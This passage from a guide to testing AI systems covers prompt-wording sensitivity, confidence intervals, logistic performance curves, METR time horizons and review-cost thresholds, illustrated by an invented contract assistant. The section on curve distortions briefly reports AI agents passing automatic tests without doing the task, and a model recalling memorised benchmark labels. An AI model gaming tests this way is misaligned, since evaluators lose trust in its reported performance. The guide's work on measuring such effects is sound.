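| Erratic | 6 | Right about half the time under every wording |

The pasted email is one of the two failing wordings for ten of the 12 questions that depend on wording. Averaged over the runs, the ten wordings score 83%, 88%, 90%, 91%, 92%, 92%, 92%, 92%, 93% and 93%. The testers can report four figures:

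- The median is 92%, the score to expect from a typical wording.
- The worst case is 83%, the score for pasted emails.
- The 10th percentile is about 88%, because nine of the ten wordings score at least that. This figure depends less than the worst case on one odd wording, but it takes a few dozen wordings to estimate it well.
- The share of questions whose result depends on the wording is 12%.

The last figure can be high even when the spread is zero. If the wrong answers to those 12 questions had been divided evenly among the ten wordings, every wording would have scored 90.6%. A lawyer asking one of the 12 questions would still have got a right or wrong answer depending on how they phrased it.

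"Worst case" also has a stricter meaning, in which a question counts as right only if the system answers it correctly in every wording. The assistant scores 78% by that measure. HELM's worst-case accuracy uses this stricter meaning, so it isn't comparable with the score on the worst single wording.

These figures don't reflect how often users choose each wording. If 40% of real questions arrive as pasted emails and the rest divide evenly among the other nine wordings, the assistant will answer about 88% of questions correctly, four points below the median.

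### Separating wording from chance

If the testers had run each wording only once, they would have counted about 18 questions as dependent on wording instead of 12. By chance, the system would almost certainly have answered the six erratic questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Repeated runs identify these questions because their results vary even when the wording stays the same.

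Real questions rarely fall into such neat groups, so testers compare how often two answers differ in correctness when the wording is the same and when it changes. In the example, the rate for the same wording is 3%, because only the six erratic questions vary and they differ in half the pairs. The rate for different wordings is 7.3%, and the extra 4.3 points come from the wording.

The subtraction works for a simple reason. Let *p* and *q* be the chances of a right answer to one question under two wordings. Then:

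- Two runs of the same wording differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first wording and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second, which average *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².
- One run of each wording differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), or *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.
- The difference between the two rates is (*p* − *q*)².

The excess is therefore the squared difference between the chances of success under two wordings, averaged over questions and pairs of wordings. Apart from sampling error, it can't be negative, so testers should look at its size as well as whether it exists.

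*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for four models on three benchmarks, with seven wordings of each question and five runs of each wording. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers from repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time across repeated runs and 17.2% of the time across different wordings. By the formula above, that difference corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between two wordings' chances of getting a correct answer to the same question. In the remaining combination, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so there were almost no correct answers that a new wording could change.

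Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs at that setting still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

A smaller version of the test costs much less to run. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), a study of how people and language models moderate online discussions, tried five versions of its instructions on a fifth of the data. It then ran the original instructions five times and calculated the agreement between runs in both cases. The models' judgements stayed broadly consistent across the versions, though some models were more sensitive to the changes than others.

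Repeating a single prompt does not show how much the results depend on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked genes from the same experimental data under two similar prompts. The lists were highly stable across runs of each prompt but differed between the two prompts. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may have been justified.

### Finding wordings that users would write

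The best source of wordings is the questions that users have already asked. Before launch, testers can describe a situation to several lawyers and have each write the question without seeing the others' versions. Language models can supply more, but their rewrites tend to be tidy. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest in *Brittlebench* (2026) that a machine rewrite may even make a question easier by standardising its language.

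Faghih and colleagues had one model rewrite each question with a specified change in structure or tone, such as making it casual or formal. They discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, and had two other models check that the rest kept the meaning. People agreed with these checks on about 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Without such a filter, more bad rewrites get through. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) checked machine-written instructions by hand in *State of What Art?* and accepted 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. The faulty ones barely affected the ranking of models, but they matter to a company measuring its own error rate.

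Reworded contract questions need a stricter check, because a small change in wording can change what is being asked. "How much notice must the supplier give?" and "How much notice do we have to give?" have different answers if the reader is the customer. Ending an agreement early is also different from letting it expire. A lawyer should read the reworded questions. When testers add typing errors, they should leave numbers, names and defined terms unchanged.

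### Wordings that can go on a scale

Some changes to a prompt can be counted and plotted on an axis. The clearest example is the number of typing errors per hundred words. When Romanou and colleagues added more and more typing errors to prompts for two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. A tester can draw a performance curve from such results and read off how many typing errors the system tolerates.

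Other countable changes gave less regular results. Extra spaces and line breaks around the prompt did little harm and showed no clear trend, while extra quotation marks caused sharper drops in performance when there were many of them. For contract questions, testers could also count the irrelevant sentences around the question in a pasted email. Tone is harder to vary in measured steps. A tester can ask for a "slightly" and a "very" impatient version, but the second won't necessarily be harder for the system.

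### The early studies and what has changed

Sclar and colleagues kept the wording of prompts the same and changed only formatting details such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the labels on answer options. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median gap of 7.5 accuracy points between the best and worst formats. The largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A format that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work well for another, so the choice of format could also change which model scored higher.

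Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of instructions in a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances. In one task, models had to write a word that didn't contain a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instructions lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Models have improved since then, and researchers have found a fault in the way many early studies scored answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One scoring method ignores what the model writes and takes the answer option the model gives the highest probability. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared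 Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

Sclar and colleagues' main results also rest on option probabilities, and the models they tested are old, so 76 points is a poor guide to what a company should expect today. But Hua and colleagues' own data show that answers to individual questions can change even when the average score is stable. Human markers checked 300 questions, each answered under all 12 templates, and only 73% were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time. For graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the study didn't measure how often repeating the same template gave a different result.

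### What newer tests found

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) measured both kinds of variation in nine open models. The table shows the results for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options.

| Measure | Ten different prompts | Five runs of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 69.5% to 73.9% | 72.6% to 72.9% |
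| Pairs of answers that agree | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Changing the prompt moved the average far more than rerunning the same prompt, which moved it by only 0.3 points. However, individual answers were nearly as unstable across runs as across prompts. About one pair of answers in six disagreed even with the same prompt. The repeated runs used a temperature of 0.7, so a company using a lower temperature would probably see fewer disagreements.

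Every model scored unusually low with one of the ten prompts, which allowed only a single letter as the reply. Mistral Large scored 49.9% with it and at least 59.2% with each of the other nine. Nalbandyan and colleagues left this prompt out of their further analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect. It probably stopped models from working out the answer before choosing, which would change the task as well as the wording. A company whose own template requires an answer with no explanation should keep such a prompt in its tests.

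Romanou and colleagues included two leading commercial models of late 2025 in their tests. They grouped the prompt changes by type and recorded the largest fall in accuracy within each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
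| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words in the prompt lowered every model's performance, but rewording without errors usually had little effect. The four models Golsefid tested also performed well on reworded prompts but badly on conflicting instructions. These figures probably overstate the losses, because each test ran only once and the lowest of several scores is likely to be one that chance pushed down. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning.

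Business tasks are closer to contract review than multiple-choice questions are. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on four such tasks: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details into set fields. The material came from 420 artificial IT problems, and the researchers ran everything five times. Their robustness score is:

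robustness = 1 − (share of answers whose content changed × share of those whose quality also changed)

If half the answers change in content and 30% of those also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 85%. Running an identical prompt twice gave an average score of 94.3%, so quality changed in about 6% of pairs by chance. That is the baseline for judging the effect of changes to the prompt.

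| Change | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| Typing, punctuation, tone or rewording | 85.5% | 90.7% | 76.2% |
| Different output format | 84.0% | 91.3% | 74.5% |
| Another language throughout | 79.2% | 89.1% | 57.0% |
| Instructions or material moved within the prompt | 76.3% | 91.2% | 63.3% |

Moving parts of the prompt did the most harm on average, but GPT-5.2 lost only two points from it. Averages over formats can mislead too. Ministral 3 8B came third overall and scored at least 88% with four output formats, but only 58% with YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. The robustness score counts any change in quality, including improvements, so a nine-point drop doesn't mean nine more errors per hundred answers.

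### Whether accuracy makes wording tests unnecessary

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that researchers should spend less effort on measuring robustness, because a model becomes robust on a task simply by mastering it. They tested nine open models on six datasets, from judging film reviews to graduate-level science, with 100 examples from each. They ran every example under 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures, and three options for stray text (none, or either of two kinds). They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

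Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer under all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of the reviews. On harder datasets, both figures were much lower.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a system that is nearly always right under every wording must nearly always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tried to allow for this by calculating the consistency expected by chance at the same accuracy. For the film reviews, the expected consistency was only 33% to 54%. But their calculation treats every example as equally difficult. Real errors cluster on hard examples, which makes answers more consistent than the calculation assumes, so almost any model would beat the chance figure.

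Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer when the prompt changes. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The study left out commercial models and severe changes to the prompt, and some of the inconsistency it measured comes from randomness rather than wording.

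Romanou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that robustness can't be inferred from average performance. Much of the disagreement comes from the teams measuring different things. Romanou and colleagues measure the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from changes to the prompt, which was more than a quarter for the commercial models. When a result is either right or wrong, its total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. That is 0.19 at a success rate of 75% and 0.03 at 97%, so a quarter of the variance amounts to few errors when a model succeeds 97% of the time.

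This argument works only if *p* is the average over the wordings that users choose. An assistant that scores 98% on lawyers' carefully written questions could still fail when users type only keywords, and no calculation based on the 98% would reveal it. A company therefore needs at least a quick test with a few very different wordings. A larger wording test will probably find little if the system is nearly always right under all of them, but is worth running if the system often fails.

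The invented contract assistant succeeds on 98% of contracts of up to 10 pages and 74% of those of more than 100, so the variance of its results is about ten times as large on the long contracts. The testers should therefore run most of their wording tests on the long contracts.

### When to fix the prompt and when to test users' wording

The company usually writes a prompt template with standing instructions, and the user adds a question. Bogavelli and colleagues keep these two parts separate in their tests. They apply typing errors and changes of tone to the user's text, and move instructions only within the template.

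The company controls the template, so it can remove that wording as a factor. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers with a fixed template to compare models by each one's best wording instead of the average. The testers should choose the wording on one set of questions and confirm its score on another, because the top scorer among many wordings owes part of its lead to luck. They should then freeze the template and retest it whenever the model or its settings change. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it got right under every wording by 4.4 points.

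If users type their own questions, a fixed template isn't enough. The company can offer a menu for common requests, such as notice periods and liability caps, so that those questions are always worded the same way. It has to test all other questions as users write them. Fixed wording also doesn't remove the randomness between runs.

Sensitivity to wording matters more when users don't notice wrong answers. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly under 80% of wordings. A lawyer who recognises a wrong answer and rephrases the question will almost certainly get the right one within five attempts. But if five lawyers each ask once in their own words and trust the reply, the chance that all five get the right answer is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better when a single success in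 five wordings was enough, and the other was better when all five had to succeed. A lawyer who relies on the assistant for a notice period may miss an error, so the company should choose the model that does better when all five must succeed.

The company's test plan already includes keywords, typing errors and rambling emails on short contracts, and keywords on 100-page contracts. The testers now add typing errors and rambling emails at 100 pages, which takes 400 more tests. They also run all four wordings at that length a second time, which takes another 800. The plan grows from 3,000 tests to 4,200, and the testers can separate the effect of wording from chance on the 100-page contracts, where the assistant makes more errors.

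## Drawing the curve: sample size, scoring and fitting

Each point on a performance curve is an estimate from a limited number of tests. If the contract assistant answers 18 of 20 questions correctly at some length, the point goes at 90%, but the true success rate could be a good deal lower or somewhat higher. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates:

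interval = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |

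Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tests. Many introductory courses teach a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works badly for small samples and for rates near 100%. For 18 successes in 20 tests, it gives an interval of 77% to 103%. For 20 successes in 20 tests, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the system is certain never to fail.

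### Shared questions and repeated documents

Suppose the assistant gets 180 of 200 questions right at 50 pages and 170 of 200 right at 75 pages (invented figures). The intervals, 85–93% and 79–89%, overlap, so a tester might conclude that the extra length made no difference. If the two levels used different questions, the tester would be right to doubt that length had an effect, because the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 6.5 points either way.

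If the levels share their seeds, the tester can compare the results question by question. Say 168 questions were right at both lengths and 18 were wrong at both. Another 12 were right only at 50 pages, and 2 were right only at 75. The 186 questions with the same result at both lengths cancel out. With *b* questions right only at the first level and *c* right only at the second:

difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

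This gives a drop of 5 points with a margin of 3.6, so the assistant very probably gets worse between 50 and 75 pages. Without the pairing, the results of the same 400 tests would be inconclusive.

Reusing material *within* a level has the opposite effect. Ten questions about one badly drafted contract tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten questions about ten contracts. The same is true of several versions of one document, or several runs of one question. A rough correction is:

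effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of tests per contract and *r* is the correlation between results on the same contract. With 20 contracts, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 tests give about as much information as 54 independent tests. A success rate of 90% then has an interval of about 79–96%, instead of the 85–93% it would have if all 200 tests were independent.

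*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows how strong this dependence can be, using repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 software tasks. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeating a task therefore gave the testers much less information than adding a new one would have.

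A tester can avoid estimating the correlation by using a bootstrap. A program draws contracts at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping all the results for each contract together, then recalculates the success rate. It repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

### Fitting a smooth curve

With five levels, a plot of five points and their intervals may be all a company needs. A fitted curve helps when the company wants to know about lengths between the tested levels, or the length at which success falls to a chosen rate. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from 100% towards zero:

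success rate = 1 / (1 + (*x*/*h*)^*b*)

In this version, *x* is the document's length, *h* is the length at which half the answers are right, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. A program finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed results most probable.

This formula puts length on a logarithmic axis, where going from 10 to 20 pages is the same distance as going from 100 to 200. A logarithmic axis suits a factor that covers a wide range and does about the same harm each time it doubles. The number of missing definitions runs from zero to a few, and zero has no logarithm, so for a factor like this the tester can use a linear axis or just report the rate at each level.

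The contract assistant's original 1,000 tests, with an invented average length for each band, give *h* = 415 pages and *b* = 1.04.

| Length band (invented figures) | Average length | Measured success | 95% interval | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 pages | 7 pages | 98% | 95–99% | 99% |
| 11–25 pages | 18 pages | 97% | 94–99% | 96% |
| 26–50 pages | 38 pages | 93% | 89–96% | 92% |
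| 51–100 pages | 75 pages | 85% | 79–89% | 86% |
| 101–200 pages | 150 pages | 74% | 68–80% | 74% |

To find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *r*, the tester turns the formula round:

length = *h* × (1/*r* − 1)^(1/*b*)

Success falls to 90% at about 50 pages and to 80% at about 110 pages. Unlike Golsefid's collapse point, these lengths don't depend on the system's own baseline. They also have intervals, and the one for the 80% length runs from about 85 to 140 pages. The 50% length, 415 pages, is more than twice as long as any contract in the test, so it isn't reliable.

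Sometimes the data show only roughly where a curve crosses a threshold. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had a model repeatedly continue its own output, inserted text partway through, and measured how often the model settled into a new pattern and stayed there. The rate reached 51% with 1,500 inserted tokens, but its Wilson interval was 41–61%, so he could place the 50% point only between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The rate then fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens and was 41% at 3,000. A logistic curve either only rises or only falls, so fitting one to all of these results would have hidden the drop.

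The same assumption can hide a sudden drop like those in *ATLAS*. Suppose an assistant's software silently cuts off every document after 120 pages. The assistant succeeds on 95% of tests at 25, 50 and 100 pages, and on 40% at 200 pages. A logistic curve fitted to equal numbers of tests at these four lengths gives 99%, 95%, 82% and 49%. The curve is too low at 100 pages and too high at 200, and it suggests a gradual decline instead of a software fault that the company could fix. Testers should always plot the measured points over the fitted curve. Where the two differ, or where neighbouring points are far apart, they should add levels in between.

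### METR's time horizon

The best-known use of a logistic curve in AI testing comes from METR, a nonprofit research organisation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the horizontal axis shows how long each one takes a skilled person. METR times hired professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid measured time, so METR used a time supplied by an expert instead.

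Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, which is *h* in the formula above. It measures task difficulty, not how long the system can work. Success rates on individual tasks near that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

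The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. The same curve would put its 90% horizon at about 18 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

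The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends partly on failures on easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. One remedy is to cap the curve slightly below 100% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks without flattening the whole curve.

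METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap that redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the test has few very long tasks and that the strongest models had nearly saturated it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

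METR extended the test in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

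### Objections to the time horizon

Some criticisms concern the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times are least certain for the longest tasks. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%.

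These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

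Nguyen and Fithian object to METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. When they let the data determine the shape of this relationship, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures, though the gains came largely from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

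Another objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he converted models' scores on another index into METR-style hours instead of using horizons that METR had measured. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own findings that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

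METR's chart is good evidence that AI systems are rapidly getting better at well-specified software tasks, but a legal department can't use it to estimate how often an assistant will misread a loan contract.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

A useful horizontal axis shows a measure that predicts failure and that users can know before they run the system. Document length is known in advance, because software can count pages as a contract arrives. The time a lawyer would need is harder to know beforehand, and it may not predict failure outside software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, human time had little correlation with AI success.

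To check whether an axis tracks difficulty, a tester can plot individual items as well as averages. If the success rate barely changes along the axis but the system nearly always succeeds on some items and nearly always fails on others, something else is making items difficult. For contracts, that might be the number of clauses or the number of definitions an answer depends on.

Another option is item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that uses the results to estimate a difficulty for each item and an ability for each system. The gap between the two predicts success. This usually fits the results better than an outside measure such as length, but a new contract has no difficulty score until several systems have tried it. Nguyen and Fithian combine the two approaches by estimating difficulty from results and then checking how well human time predicts it.

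People's sense of difficulty would be a convenient axis, because users could apply it without measuring anything. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested that idea in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families tasks in addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information. For each item, they estimated how likely people were to fail.

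The models did better on items that people find easier, so human difficulty predicts success to some extent. But no model was reliably free of mistakes on any range of easy items. The newer, larger models also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, many of which human checkers missed. These models date from 2023 or earlier. Current ones make far fewer errors on easy items, but METR still saw occasional failures on very easy tasks in its 2026 data. A tester therefore has to measure the easy end of the curve instead of assuming that it starts at 100%.

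A single axis also can't show that a question is easy in one respect and hard in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by introducing ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method in which a language model rates each question on 18 scales, using written criteria for each level. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and outside influences such as how unusual the question is. The researchers used ADeLe to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. For each scale, they plotted a model's success against demand and took the level at which success falls to 50% as the model's ability.

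The ratings can then predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. For well-known models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. For comparison, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, predicting success every time would be right 80% of the time. More impressively, the ratings also beat predictors built from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen in training. A company could try this on a small scale by rating each contract question for the number of clauses it combines, then checking whether that rating predicts errors better than page count does.

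### What can distort the curve

Intervals account only for chance variation, so a curve with narrow intervals and a good fit can still be wrong. Automatic grading is a common source of error. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time at every level, but harder questions lead to longer answers, and the grader makes more mistakes on long answers. If it accepts 98% of correct short answers, 85% of correct long ones, and 5% of wrong answers of either length, the measured success rate falls from 89% on short answers to 77% on long ones, even though the system is equally accurate on both.

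To detect this, people regrade a sample of answers at every level. If the grader's agreement with them drops as answers get longer, the curve is partly measuring the grader. The tester can then correct each level:

true rate = (share the grader passed − *w*) / (*a* − *w*)

Here *a* is the share of right answers the grader accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) gives back the true 90%. Graders can also err in the other direction by accepting long, confident wrong answers, which makes the curve look flatter than it should. Automatic software tests have a similar weakness, because an AI agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task. METR searches its results for such cases, and several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a horizon.

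A model that recognises the test data can also flatten the curve. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) report a clear case in *LCM*, where they used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare their own coding agent, Volt, with Anthropic's Claude Code on OOLONG, a long-document test. One task was to count how many of 3,182 questions belonged to a certain category. Opus 4.6 recalled the labels instead of working them out, writing in its reasoning that it had matched the questions to the original labelled dataset and had the exact answer.

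Ehrlich and Blackman removed every task whose written reasoning showed signs of this. Claude Code's average fell from 72.0 to 70.3, while Volt's rose from 74.3 to 74.8, so Volt's lead grew from 2.3 points to 4.5. The filtering therefore favoured their own product, though they also published the unfiltered scores. The shortcuts were most common at the longest lengths, where they distort a curve most. A model that has memorised the answer doesn't need to read the document, so its score stays high at any length. They couldn't filter the scores of the model running without either agent, because they had no written reasoning to inspect.

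The usual sign of recognition is a higher score on published items than on new ones of the same difficulty. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Something other than recognition may explain the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and most of the drop came from a few optimisation problems, a type of task that Opus 4.6 handles well.

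Differences in computing budget cause another distortion. Current models can use from a few hundred to millions of tokens on reasoning and tool calls before they answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. It allowed 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, instead of the typical 64,000. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it allowed 10 million instead of 1 million. Scores on these two benchmarks, on cybersecurity tasks and on a test of command-line work kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens, so a test with a small budget can understate how far they have improved.

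Not all of that improvement would carry over to ordinary use. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one of the two set-ups they learned after each submission whether it was correct. A contract assistant has to answer once, without that feedback. The FrontierMath result also rests on only 12 problems. But the general finding applies to any performance curve. If hard items need more reasoning than the token budget allows, success drops at the hard levels because the model runs out of tokens. Testers can check for this by raising the budget at one hard level and seeing whether the score rises. They should give every system the budget that users will have, at every level, and report what it was.

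A limit on answer length can have the same effect, as it did in Jain and Velingker's tests. Affected answers may stop mid-sentence or contain reasoning but no conclusion, and most providers' software reports why a model stopped writing. If 2% of answers hit the limit at 10 pages and 30% do at 200 pages, the limit may cause much of the decline, and the tester should raise it and rerun the affected levels.

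Finally, different levels may contain different kinds of item. METR considers this the main source of uncertainty in its horizons, because with only about 230 tasks, the types that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the result. The problem often shows up as a bump or sudden step at one level, but a smooth curve can have it too. Testers can address it by drawing a separate curve for each kind of item. The invented company's testers can draw one for purchasing and one for lending, although each curve will have wider intervals with only 100 tests per point.

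## Deciding which cases a person must review

Checking an answer costs money whether or not the answer is wrong. For a group of similar contracts, review pays for itself when:

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

Suppose that at the invented company a review costs $60, a reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers, and each wrong answer that gets through costs $2,000 on average. Review saves money when the error rate is above 60 / (0.80 × 2,000), or 3.75%. The contract assistant's measured error rates are 2% and 3% in the two bands up to 25 pages, and 7%, 15% and 26% in the three longer bands. The company therefore sets the review threshold at 25 pages, and a lawyer checks every answer about a longer contract.

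| Per 1,000 contracts (invented figures) | Contracts reviewed | Wrong answers left | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing, no review | 0 | 48 | $96,400 |
| Purchasing, review over 25 pages | 300 | 23 | $64,500 |
| Purchasing, review everything | 1,000 | 10 | $79,300 |
| Lending, no review | 0 | 145 | $289,000 |
| Lending, review over 25 pages | 850 | 32 | $115,200 |
| Lending, review everything | 1,000 | 29 | $117,800 |

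Purchasing cuts its errors from 4.8% to 2.3% by reviewing 30% of its contracts. Lending has to review 85% of its contracts to cut errors from 14.5% to 3.2%. Exempting short contracts saves lending only $2,600 per thousand contracts, so it may prefer to review everything rather than defend the exemption.

The three cost figures are averages, and a company can replace them where it has better estimates. A missed error in a liability cap probably costs far more than one in a notice address, so questions about caps deserve a lower threshold. Long contracts may take longer to review, but in the longest band a review is worth up to 0.26 × 0.80 × 2,000, or $416. The rule also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they did so for 1% of right answers, the break-even error rate would rise from 3.75% to about 4.9%.

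### How many tests it takes to skip review

With only 200 tests per band, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the error rate is 5.0% for contracts of up to 10 pages and 6.4% for those of 11–25 pages. Both are above 3.75%, so the tests don't yet justify leaving these contracts unreviewed.

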